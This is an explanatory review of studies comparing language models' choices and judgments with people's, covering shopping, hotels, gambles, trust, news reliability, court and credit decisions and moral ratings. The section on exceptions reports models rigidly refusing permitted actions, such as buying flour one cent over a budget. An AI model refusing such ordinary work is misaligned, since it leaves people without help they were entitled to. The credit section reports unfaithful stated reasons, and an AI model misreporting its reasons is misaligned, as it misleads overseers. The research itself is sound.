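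Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, and GPT-5.4 scored their quality. Twelve models then chose between neighbouring versions. Each model first read a sentence that suggested either pleasure or practicality, then saw the options. In one pair of these sentences, the shopper either deserved a treat after a demanding project or was making an ordinary purchase. In another, the shopper paid either with a gift card or from a current account.

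No people answered these questions. The human benchmark is borrowed from the theory and from earlier consumer research.

All 12 models chose the premium product more often after the pleasure-related sentences than after the practical ones, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The sentence about a treat raised premium choices by 248% over its practical counterpart, and the gift card raised them by 36%. Most of the difference came from the practical sentences, because the models already leaned towards premium products without any context.

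Some of the models may have been following instructions. One practical sentence said the shopper wanted a replacement "without overpaying", and another described a web page sorted by price. A model that then recommends the cheaper knife is doing roughly what the user asked. The gift card is much weaker evidence of what the shopper wants, and it had the smallest effect.

### The same shift from different weights

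The theory predicts a change in the weights as well as in the choice. In its simplest form, a shopper buys the fancy jam if this score is positive:

score = quality weight × difference in quality − price weight × difference in price

In this example with invented numbers, the fancy jam is 2 steps better and 3 steps more expensive than the standard jam, and a person and two models all start with weights of 1 on quality and price. After reading a practical sentence, each scores the fancy jam at 2 − 3 = −1 and buys the standard one. The table shows how a sentence about pleasure could raise all three scores to 1 in different ways.

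| Decider | Quality weight | Price weight | Bonus for the fancy jam | Score at 3 steps more expensive | Score at 4 steps more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| First model | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three now buy the fancy jam, but only the person gives less weight to price than before. The first model gives more weight to both cues. The second weighs them as before but has a general bias toward premium products. Their choices differ if the price rises further. The person still buys the fancy jam, the first model switches back and the second favors neither.

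Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test on ten of the models. They raised the premium product's price in small steps, up to double, and separately varied its quality. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

preference for premium = *a* + *b*·log(ratio) + *c*·pleasure + *d*·pleasure·log(ratio)

Here "ratio" is either the factor by which the price was raised or the premium product's quality divided by the standard one's, and "pleasure" is 1 after a pleasure-related sentence and 0 after a practical one. The coefficient *c* measures a general shift towards premium products, and *d* measures a change in sensitivity to the ratio. The theory predicts a positive *d* for both ratios, which would weaken the negative effect of price and strengthen the positive effect of quality.

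Ten models and five pairs of sentences gave 50 combinations. Sensitivity to price and sensitivity to quality both moved as predicted in 26% of them, both moved the opposite way in 12%, and only one moved as predicted in 62%. Random directions would give 25%, 25% and 50% on average, so the prediction did only slightly better than chance. For example, Qwen3-32B became more sensitive to both price and quality after a sentence about enjoying the product, but less sensitive to both after one about wanting an upgrade.

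Every model preferred lower prices and higher quality after both kinds of sentence, so the choices were not random. On average, doubling the price ratio lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44.

However, the test is stricter than the theory, which requires only that the quality weight rise relative to the price weight. In the table, the first model's ratio of quality weight to price weight rises from 1 to 1.75, but the model would fail the test because its price weight also rose. Some of the 62% may therefore fit the theory. It is also unclear how many people would pass with all five pairs of sentences, since nobody has tried them on people in this form.

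Other results fit the idea that the models first identify the type of purchase. When eight earlier shopping questions in the prompt all had practical sentences, seven open models chose the premium product 49% of the time on a question with neither kind of sentence, compared with 74% when all eight had sentences about pleasure. But a model could also infer from the earlier questions that the shopper likes nice things, without sorting purchases into types. Sun and colleagues mention a similar explanation for their results.

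Reasoning first did not make four Qwen models less responsive to the wording, and it made two of them more responsive. With reasoning, all four shifted both sensitivities in the predicted direction, but only when the sentence was almost an explicit instruction about what to focus on.

### What a hotel room is worth

A ratio of weights can put a price on each feature of a hotel room, as it did on Mara's journey time:

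willingness to pay = −(weight of the feature) / (weight of one extra dollar)

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated this for three models. Each model chose one room from each of 240 pairs on a user's behalf. The room features and the human values came from a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel by Lorenzo Masiero and colleagues. The table gives values in Hong Kong dollars, averaged over two runs with the rooms in opposite orders.

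| Feature | People (2015) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 352 | 240 | 252 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 421 | 258 | 161 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,273 | 378 | 159 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,425 | 730 | 421 |

The models favored all the features that people favored, but weighted them differently. Of the features in the table, people valued the view most, while all three models ranked club access first and cancellation second. Llama's figure for club access is an extrapolation, because room prices in the experiment differed by at most HK$1,600.

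Part of the difference came from the descriptions. The prompt explained that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, but said only that the view was of the harbour. Removing the explanation of the club roughly halved the club's value for all three models. Adding famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the view roughly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. However, both edits also changed what was on offer, and a person would probably pay more for a club that serves breakfast than for one that might not.

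Information about the user had a much larger effect. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. This figure is an example of the unstable ratio described earlier. It shows that Gemini nearly ignored the price, but it is a poor measure of how much Gemini valued the club. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so there were no trade-offs to estimate.

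The method also failed for several smaller models. Some tended to choose the first room whatever it offered, and some of the regressions implied a preference for higher prices.

### Averages without the individuals behind them

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, compared models with people more closely by repeating six published conjoint studies in political science with language models as the respondents. The studies covered subjects such as immigration, housing and election candidates. Each simulated respondent received the demographic details of one real respondent and saw the same profiles that person had seen. The human answers came from the original studies.

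One study tested five models in 13 experimental setups and compared their choices with people's at several levels. In every setup, the models matched people on how often each attribute value appeared among the chosen profiles. But they often failed to match the combinations of values in those profiles, and no model reached the required accuracy in predicting which profile each person chose.

Suppose half of the flats that people choose are cheap and small and the other half are expensive and large, while simulated respondents choose all four combinations of rent and size equally often. In both groups, half of the chosen flats are cheap and half are large, so the averages match. But the simulated choices don't show that people accept a high rent only in return for more space.

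Even the match on averages is weaker than it sounds, because the test was lenient. Hung and colleagues measured the difference between two distributions with the *Hellinger distance*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that do not overlap. A value below 0.3 counted as a match. If 80% of the flats that people choose are cheap, and a simulated respondent picks flats by tossing a coin, the distance is

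√(1 − √(0.8 × 0.5) − √(0.2 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.23

Choices made by coin flip would pass the test. The researchers also required a high correlation across all attribute values, but some correlation would appear whoever was choosing, because each value of an attribute with two options appears far more often than each value of an attribute with ten.

The average marginal component effects (AMCEs) are better evidence, since they would all be about zero for the coin. The models usually got the direction of an effect right, but often not its size. The typical error was frequently above 5 percentage points, about the size of the median effect in well-known studies of this kind. Changing the model often altered the estimates by more than sampling error would. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, made much less difference.

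The published results were probably in the models' training data, which should have made the match better than it would be for a new study. But the test on individual choices may be too demanding, because people apply their own weights inconsistently and the required score was fixed at 0.7, with no allowance for how often people would repeat their own answers. Hung and colleagues also left out advanced reasoning models, partly because of their cost.

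### Choosing between gambles

Choices between gambles can be checked against a standard that choices between flats or jams lack, because a decider who cares only about the average payoff should always take the option with the higher expected value. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with this ideal decider and with 360 people in the United States. The comparison is matched because the people and models chose between the same gambles, although the people did not receive every version of the instructions.

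There were three pairs of gambles, each of which also appeared as a choice between losses.

| Option A | Expected value | Option B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | $33.00 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for certain | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

The researchers compared deciders by correlating how often each chose an option across all versions of the questions. The leading commercial models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the ideal decider at 0.86 or more. Models built mainly for conversation, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with it at less than 0.5. People correlated with it at only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Neither group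 of models chose much like people did. The closest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with people at 0.42.

The conversational models were far more sensitive than people to the order of the options and to whether the gambles involved gains or losses. In these respects, people were more like the reasoning models. However, the human figures are shares of a group, which stay the same if equal numbers of people switch in opposite directions. Individuals may therefore have changed their choices more than the figures show.

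With three pairs of gambles, each pair also has a large effect on the results. In the first pair, choosing the "wrong" option costs 36 cents on average, so preferring it is hardly a mistake.

Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same families to find out why models fall into the two groups. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. Other pairs showed a similar difference, which suggests that training in mathematical reasoning is largely responsible for the split.

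### Odds described and odds observed

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. Ge and colleagues imitated experience by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The models did not sample the gambles themselves, so the task was closer to reading someone else's records than to learning from experience.

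When shown a list of payoffs, the leading models moved away from the ideal decider, usually by a moderate amount for reasoning models and a large amount for conversational ones. Most of the open reasoning models also changed a lot, so reasoning did not fully protect against this shift. People, by contrast, came closer to the ideal when they saw the payoffs.

The researchers also fitted prospect theory to the choices, and the result is a reason to be cautious about reading weights off a regression. In their version, the subjective value of winning an amount *x* is *x* raised to the power *σ*. If *σ* is 1, twice the money feels twice as good, and if it is lower, large prizes lose some of their appeal.

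Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of the theory to people's choices between gambles with stated odds. The first allows people to be less consistent about losses than about gains, and it gives them a *σ* of 0.87, close to that of most of the models. The second uses a single level of consistency and gives people a *σ* of 0.04. Winning $5,000 feels 36% better than winning $3,500 with the first value, but only 1.4% better with the second. The two versions fit about equally well, but the first implies that people and models value money similarly, while the second implies that they value it very differently. Ge and colleagues prefer the first because the second cannot separate a dislike of losses from consistency when every outcome is a loss.

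### What asking for an explanation did

The models gave their choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence brought most models' choices closer to the ideal decider's, while asking for mathematics often moved them away again. But both kinds of explanation made Claude Haiku 4.5's choices less like the ideal. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed.

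Ge and colleagues did not control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, so it is unclear whether the explanations or the request alone changed the choices. Either way, a researcher who asks a model for reasons may be studying different choices from those it would otherwise have made.

### Predicting what people will choose

A model that chooses by expected value may still be able to predict that people do not. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this by asking five models to predict people's choices between gambles. The human choices, on 9,831 problems, came from an existing collection. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before predicting.

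| Decider | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the option with the higher expected value, but people did so much less reliably. Its predictions were still better than the rule of always choosing the higher expected value, which correlates with people's choices at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

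Predicting one person's choice can make even a good forecaster look more decisive than the people it predicts. If 70% of people choose a gamble, the best guess for any one person is always that gamble. Liu and colleagues also asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option, which avoids this problem, and the results were similar.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but not generally more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's choices was 0.60, compared with 0.64 when it reasoned step by step, and its answers without that reasoning were best described as a mixture of taking the odds at face value and ignoring them.

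People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, the models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's in an earlier experiment, and both were close to what one would infer if the person had chosen rationally. GPT-4o thus seems to have learned what people believe about others' choices better than it learned how people actually choose. The causal theories that Nisbett and Wilson described are also beliefs about how people choose.

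These five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for newer ones. Ge and colleagues tested newer models, but asked them what they would choose, not what they expected people to choose. If a reasoning model uses its own choices as a guide to people's choices, it should make the same error as GPT-4o, or a larger one. But it may have learned more about how people behave, and Sun and colleagues cite recent work in which models predicted human behaviour accurately. Researchers could test this directly by asking newer models both what they would choose and what they expect people to choose, using gambles whose human results are not yet public.

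### When people break a rule and models do not

People often give instructions when they delegate a task, but instructions rarely cover every case. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) gave 303 people and 13 models the same six scenarios, so their answers can be compared directly. In one, a friend asks you to spend no more than $10 on flour for a birthday cake, but the shop charges slightly more. Each scenario had ten levels, from a trivial breach of the rule to a serious one. Each person saw one level of each scenario, so about 30 people judged each level.

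When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it, but the models almost always refused. In another scenario, a customer wanted to return a shirt that had arrived torn to a shop that accepted returns only of shirts in their original condition. Most people (72.7%) accepted the return, but the models refused it in most of their answers. The researchers compared people with models from four developers on all 60 combinations of scenario and level. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in every combination, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, in all but 12.

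People also responded to the size of the breach. When a delivery was 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, 59.6% approved it, but when it was 15 miles outside, 90.6% refused. The models mostly refused both. People weighed the distance against the downsides of refusing, while the models' decisions depended almost entirely on whether the delivery was outside the permitted area.

The human answers show how people commonly judge these cases, but an employer may want something different. The people surveyed didn't have to answer to a manager for a result such as a late delivery. A company might also prefer an assistant that asks before breaking a rule, though following the rule seems to help no one when it leaves a cake without flour.

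DiSorbo and colleagues tried to make the models more flexible by telling them to reason within an ethical framework. This changed the models' stated reasons but barely changed their decisions. When GPT-4o was told to consider consequences, it refused to buy the flour, and its stated reason was that the friend might be upset. When it was told to consider virtues, it refused on the grounds that spending the extra cent would be a minor breach of integrity. Either framework could reasonably support a refusal, but because the reasons changed with the instructions while the decision stayed the same, the reasons probably did not produce the decision.

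Step-by-step reasoning made the models' decisions slightly more human-like. Fine-tuning on people's answers worked much better, especially when the training examples included people's explanations as well as their decisions. After fine-tuning on 50 such examples, OpenAI's models made more human-like decisions even in scenarios unrelated to the one in the training data.

One reason may be that a decision alone fits too many rules. A model that learns only that people accepted the torn shirt could conclude that shops should accept all returns, or that customers are always right. One participant wrote that customers should not pay for something that wasn't their fault. This explanation identifies the cue that mattered and also applies to late parcels and faulty kettles. It would help the model even if it wasn't the real reason for that participant's decision, as long as it describes how most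 people decide. Explanations also give the model more text to learn from, and a comparison with irrelevant explanations of the same length would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra text.

### Agreement on direction, disagreement on size

In the studies of products, hotels and political choices, models usually agreed with people about the direction in which a cue should shift a decision, but disagreed about the size of the shift. Using human benchmarks borrowed from other studies cannot fully explain this, because the simulated respondents in the political studies saw the same profiles as real people and still got the sizes of the effects wrong. Agreement on direction helps Mara little, because the choice between Cedar Street and Dock Street depends on how much each cue matters.

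The results on gambles and exceptions suggest a second pattern, in which models apply a formula or a rule where people make allowances. Gemini's treatment of the student also fits, since a real student might pay slightly more for a room they could cancel. But other results clearly don't fit. Conversational models reacted more than people did to the order of two gambles, which no formula would justify. The Qwen models changed their choice of product when only the stated occasion changed, even with reasoning. And with lists of past payoffs, people came closer to the formula while the leading models moved away from it.

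## People and models judging persons, claims and cases

Everyone who reads a flat's listing sees the same figure for the rent, but a parent choosing a babysitter has to infer the sitter's honesty from a description before deciding how much it matters. A person and a language model can therefore disagree about a babysitter because they form different impressions, because they weigh the same impression differently, or because one of them answers less consistently.

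### Trusting a manager, a borrower or a babysitter

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models with about 1,000 people in five scenarios. Participants said how far they would trust a senior manager, how much they would lend a friend to start a business, how much they would donate to a friend's charity, how many days they would travel with a guide, or how many hours they would leave a child with a babysitter.

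The researchers varied three traits that psychologists commonly treat as the basis of trust: competence, benevolence (caring about other people's interests) and integrity (holding to sound principles). Each description presented a person as high or low on each trait and gave their gender, religion and age. Each scenario had 144 descriptions, and each model answered each one 12 times. About 200 people took part in each scenario, each judging one description. Both people and models then completed a questionnaire rating the person described on the three traits.

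Lerman and Dover then regressed the answers on these ratings and the demographic details. The table shows the results for two scenarios and three of the models. Each weight is the change in the loan or the babysitting time for one extra point on a five-point rating.

| Scenario and trait | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: competence | $4,148 | $16,524 | $5,923 | $17,573 |
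| Loan: benevolence | −$7,508 | −$1,905 | −$527 | −$5,577 |
| Loan: integrity | $8,910 | $9,902 | $4,823 | $10,335 |
| Loan: variation explained | 4% | 54% | 64% | 57% |
| Babysitter: competence | 1.9 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.3 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Babysitter: benevolence | −0.6 hours | 0.2 hours | 0.6 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Babysitter: integrity | 1.5 hours | 1.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Babysitter: variation explained | 21% | 84% | 80% | 83% |

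Lerman and Dover conclude that the models' trust resembles people's but is more consistent and more extreme. The models' answers were easier to predict from the traits, but it is less clear that the models gave the traits more weight.

### Separating weights from noise

An extra point of competence added more babysitting hours to people's answers than to GPT-5's, even though competence correlated with hours more weakly for people (0.48) than for GPT-5 (0.83). The weaker correlation is not evidence that people gave competence less weight, because noise in the answers shrinks correlations. In a linear regression like this one, noise makes the weights less precise but does not systematically shrink them. It did shrink the weights of Mara's erratic brother, which came from a logistic regression.

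The models formed stronger impressions than people did. When the description of the babysitter changed from low to high competence, GPT-5's rating of her competence rose by 2.0 points and people's by 1.4. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives about 2.4 extra hours for GPT-5 and 2.6 for people, if we ignore any effect of the description on the other two ratings. People gave each point more weight, which roughly cancelled out GPT-5's stronger reaction to the description.

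For loans, GPT-5's weight on competence was four times as large as people's, but GPT-5 may just have suggested larger loans in general. Dividing the weight on integrity by the weight on competence avoids this problem. For loans, this ratio was about 2.1 for people and 0.6 to 1.6 for the five models. For the manager, it was 1.8 for people and 1.0 to 1.6 for the models. For the babysitter, people's ratio of 0.8 was within the models' range. People may therefore care relatively more than models do about the integrity of a borrower or a manager, but their weights are imprecise, especially for loans.

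Much of the noise in people's answers probably comes from having to name an amount. One person might think of a business loan as $5,000 and another as $50,000, even if both would lend twice as much to an honest friend as to a dishonest one. In the manager scenario, where participants rated their trust on a five-point scale, the regression explained 62% of the variation for people and 68% to 82% for the models. Because each person judged only one description, the study can't show whether individuals were erratic or were consistent but differed from one another. Lerman and Dover acknowledge that the models, in contrast, judged every description many times.

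This noise also limits how closely a person and a model can agree. The regression's predictions correlate at about 0.20 with people's loans and 0.74 with GPT-5's. By the lens model equation, even if people and GPT-5 weighed the traits identically, their loans would correlate at only about 0.15, unless both also responded to something the regression leaves out.

Lerman and Dover also report that people merged the three traits into a general impression of a good person, while the models kept them more separate. In the loan scenario, ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.87 for people and at 0.48 to 0.72 for the models. However, some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, which would produce a correlation even if each person kept the traits apart.

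The benevolence and integrity ratings are also so highly correlated (0.87) that their weights are hard to separate. People appear to lend $7,508 less for each additional point of benevolence and $8,910 more for each point of integrity, but benevolence ratings alone had almost no correlation with the size of the loan (0.01). The apparent penalty for benevolence may be an artefact of the overlap between the two ratings.

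Another problem is that participants gave the ratings after deciding. Someone who has just offered a friend a large loan may rate the friend as more honest to justify it, so the rating would result from the decision instead of informing it. The researchers could avoid this by replacing the ratings in the regression with the high or low descriptions, which they had assigned independently of participants' decisions.

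### Gender, age and religion

All five models lent men $1,912 to $7,684 more than women, and 60-year-olds $10,788 to $34,683 more than 20-year-olds. GPT-5 lent Muslims about $6,200 less than Christians, and GPT-4o mini lent them about $5,000 less. Four of the five models lent Jewish borrowers more than Christian ones. The models showed few such differences when they judged the manager or the babysitter.

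People lent men $4,270 less than women and lent 60-year-olds $4,174 less than 20-year-olds, but neither difference was statistically significant. Lerman and Dover conclude that people were less biased than the models. But with about 200 widely varying answers, the study could easily have missed a bias of a few thousand dollars in people. The contrast between people and models is more convincing for age, because the models' age effects were so large. Age might be relevant to a loan, since older borrowers may have more experience, but each description already indicated how competent the borrower was.

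### Rating news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models to label 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. The models saw the text of each homepage but no definition of reliability. The researchers compared the labels with the ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess sites on factual accuracy, editorial standards and transparency.

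The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on reliable sites. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of them unreliable, and GPT-4o mini called 32% unreliable. All six models mislabelled reliable sites more often when the sites leaned right. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training data, so the models may confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with unreliable sites that use similar language.

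The researchers' main claim is that models can match expert ratings while relying on word associations and prior knowledge instead of evidence. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, makes the stronger claim that models often match people's responses "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

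Part of the evidence comes from words each model listed to explain its rating and words from the homepage that it identified as decisive. For unreliable sites, the explanatory words often included "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and the decisive words included "trump" and "biden". *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the study, notes that "politics" was common for both reliable and unreliable sites.

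These keywords are stated reasons, so they may not have influenced the ratings. A model that recognized a site and relied on its reputation could still cite "conspiracy" afterwards to justify the label. The researchers could have tested this by deleting the politicians' names from a homepage and checking whether the rating changed.

The study's one counterfactual test gives better evidence. When the models received only a site's address instead of the address and homepage, their F1-scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell surprisingly little, from 0.86 to 0.78 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini. The models must therefore have learned something during training about many of these sites, or about what their names suggest.

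This does not prove that the models ignored the homepage when they had it, because the name and the homepage usually support the same rating, as the rent and the journey did for Alder Street. A more informative test would show models the homepage of an unreliable site under the name of a reliable one. People also judge newspapers by reputation, and the researchers did not ask any people to rate the sites by name alone.

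### Whether people and models had different grounds

The direct comparison with people was much smaller. Fifty people and a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure for 27 Italian news sites. They selected and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, then decided whether the site was reliable.

People and Gemini nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini usually placed transparency about ownership in its top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People gave higher ranks to manipulative language and professional writing.

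The ratings were not similar, so these rankings can't show that similar ratings rest on different grounds. People's verdicts had almost no relationship with NewsGuard's, and Gemini rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. Gemini and people agreed about unreliable sites, but Gemini rejected most sites, so it would have agreed with people on most of the unreliable ones anyway.

The models' ratings resembled those of NewsGuard's experts, but the experts did not rank the criteria. If they had, their ranking might have been closer to Gemini's than to the participants'. Loru and colleagues point out that Gemini's emphasis on ownership matches professional fact-checking practice.

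The rankings are also weak evidence of the reasons people or Gemini actually used. Gemini chose its criteria before it saw any content, so its ranking is a general view about what makes news reliable, the kind of answer that Ericsson and Simon distrusted. Loru and colleagues attribute people's preference for accuracy to careful reasoning and Gemini's to word associations, but the same ranking cannot support both interpretations without further evidence.

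The claim may still be true. To test it, researchers could remove the owner's name from some pages, make the language of others more emotional, and add factual errors to a third group. If people and models rated the original pages similarly but responded differently to these changes, this would show that they relied on different cues.

### How a court weighs its cases

Weller and Barkett estimated weights from models' decisions instead of asking the models for their criteria. They used 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases under Article 6, which protects the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no features in nine groups, such as delay and legal counsel. Ten models then received a structured profile of each case and decided whether there had been a violation.

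The cosine between the court's weights and a model's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark results predicted its similarity to the court. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Mistral Large all scored close to zero, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.84.

The researchers then described the court's weights to the models, calling some features strong indicators and others moderate or weak. The table shows the effect on five models.

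| Model | Cosine without guidance | Cosine with the court's weights described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The first three improvements were statistically significant, and the last two models had little room to improve. These models could therefore apply the court's policy once it was put into words, even if they did not do so by default. The larger Qwen models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly.

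Telling models how their weights differed from the court's and asking them to correct themselves was less reliable. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's cosine by 0.76 but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's by 0.35.

Across the ten models and three conditions, cosine and accuracy correlated at 0.85. Some correlation is expected, because accuracy here means agreement with the court's decisions, and a model that weighs the features as the court did will usually reach the same decision. The 30 results also come from only ten models, so they are not independent.

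A more serious weakness is that GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest cosine, also coded the features of the cases. If it tended to mark a feature as present when the case already looked like a violation to it, the coded features would suit its own way of deciding. This cannot explain all the results, since Grok 4.1 Fast did almost as well and the closely related GPT-5.4-nano did worst. But the ranking of the top models is uncertain until lawyers, or at least a different model, have coded a sample of the cases.

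The court also decided from full case files rather than 45 yes-or-no features, and a regression on those features predicted its decisions only moderately well. Omitted facts may have distorted the court's estimated weights, so a model's weights could have a low cosine with the court's partly because the model lacked information that the court had.

### A bank's labels and protected traits

Weller and Barkett repeated the analysis on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, each described by 20 cues and labelled as a good or bad risk. They evaluated five models on 600 applicants, half good risks and half bad. A regression on the cues predicted 71.5% of the labels correctly. The models matched only 44% to 54% of the labels, about as many as guessing would, and their cosines ranged from −0.25 to 0.06.

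Regressions on the same cues predicted the models' decisions very well, so the models were not answering at random. But they had very different standards. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% that way. Cosine similarity misses this difference because it compares the regression weights and leaves out the constant. Two lenders could weigh every cue identically and still give most applicants different answers if one required a much higher total score.

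Describing the bank's policy to the models raised their cosines by 0.01 to 0.24, but none exceeded 0.21. The models did adopt some of the policy's weights, such as the one on the applicant's checking account, whose average share rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The bank's policy also placed weight on two protected traits, with a share of 0.16 for marital status and sex combined and 0.13 for being a foreign worker. The models' average share for marital status and sex went from 0.08 to 0.07. Their share for foreign-worker status fell in four models and did not rise in the fifth.

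Weller and Barkett suggest that the models resisted using protected traits, though they acknowledge that the models may also have trouble adopting arbitrary policies. Some of the fall could be arithmetic, because giving the checking account a larger share of the weight leaves less for other cues. Researchers could separate these explanations with a policy that gives weight to a harmless but irrelevant cue. If models adopted that weight and still ignored foreign-worker status, they would be treating the protected trait differently.

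The interpretation also depends on what the labels record. Weller and Barkett treat them as decisions by credit officers. If they instead record whether borrowers repaid their loans, the regression shows which cues predicted repayment, not how the bank weighed them. A weight on foreign-worker status would then not be evidence that an officer had discriminated, and the models' low scores would mean that they predicted repayment poorly, not that they departed from a bank's policy.

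### A stated weight that did not match

The credit study also compared how important models said the cues were for each applicant with how they used them. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. Models gave protected traits little weight in their decisions, however, and Weller and Barkett call this mismatch an example of unfaithful reasoning.

The size of the mismatch depends on when Claude gave these labels, which Weller and Barkett do not specify. Without guidance, foreign-worker status had a share of 0.15 in Claude's decisions, more than the bank's 0.13 and close to the bank's share for employment history (0.17), so Claude could reasonably have called it important. After the researchers described the bank's policy, its share in Claude's decisions fell to 0.03. If the labels come from that condition, they clearly don't match Claude's decisions,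 but Claude may have been repeating that description instead of reporting its own weights.

A label of how important a cue was for one applicant also differs from the cue's weight across all applicants, as Freedman and Toni showed when they distinguished weights from drivers. Researchers could check the labels by changing only each applicant's foreign-worker status and seeing whether Claude's decision changes more often when it had labelled that status highly important.

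### Changing a word in a moral judgment

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested whether people and models respond alike when a small edit changes what an action means. They changed a few words in each of 30 descriptions of good and bad actions from an earlier study, in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's. In one description, a person "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", and the edit changed "shame" to "shave".

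Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. The table shows three examples.

| Change | People: original | People: reworded | GPT-4o mini: original | GPT-4o mini: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" or "shave" him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
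| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" or "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats or rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

Across all 30 actions, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points. The models' ratings moved less, by 0.42 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments. Noise in people's answers cannot explain the difference. Individual ratings varied widely, but each version had nearly 200 raters, so chance would usually move an average by only about 0.2 points.

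On the original actions, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. A correlation this high is easy to reach, because people rated nearly all of these actions as clearly good or clearly bad. Based on the published averages, a rater who gave every good action one score and every bad action another would correlate with people at 0.99. On the reworded actions, the models' correlations were between 0.46 and 0.64.

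People were right to change their ratings, since the rewording usually changed what had happened. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models respond more to similar wording than to similar meaning. That fits the results for GPT-4o mini, which rated the two versions almost identically overall, but the ratings from Llama and Centaur changed about half as much as people's did. GPT-4o mini also rated killing rats differently from killing cats, though it rated both negatively.

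Some of the new sentences are odd. One describes closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and a model might treat "mosquito" as a mistake for "neighbour". The models were told that strange words were not errors, but they may have ignored this. It would help to include some edits that produce ordinary sentences and others that change the words but not the meaning. The four models are also much older than today's, and none was a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to current models.

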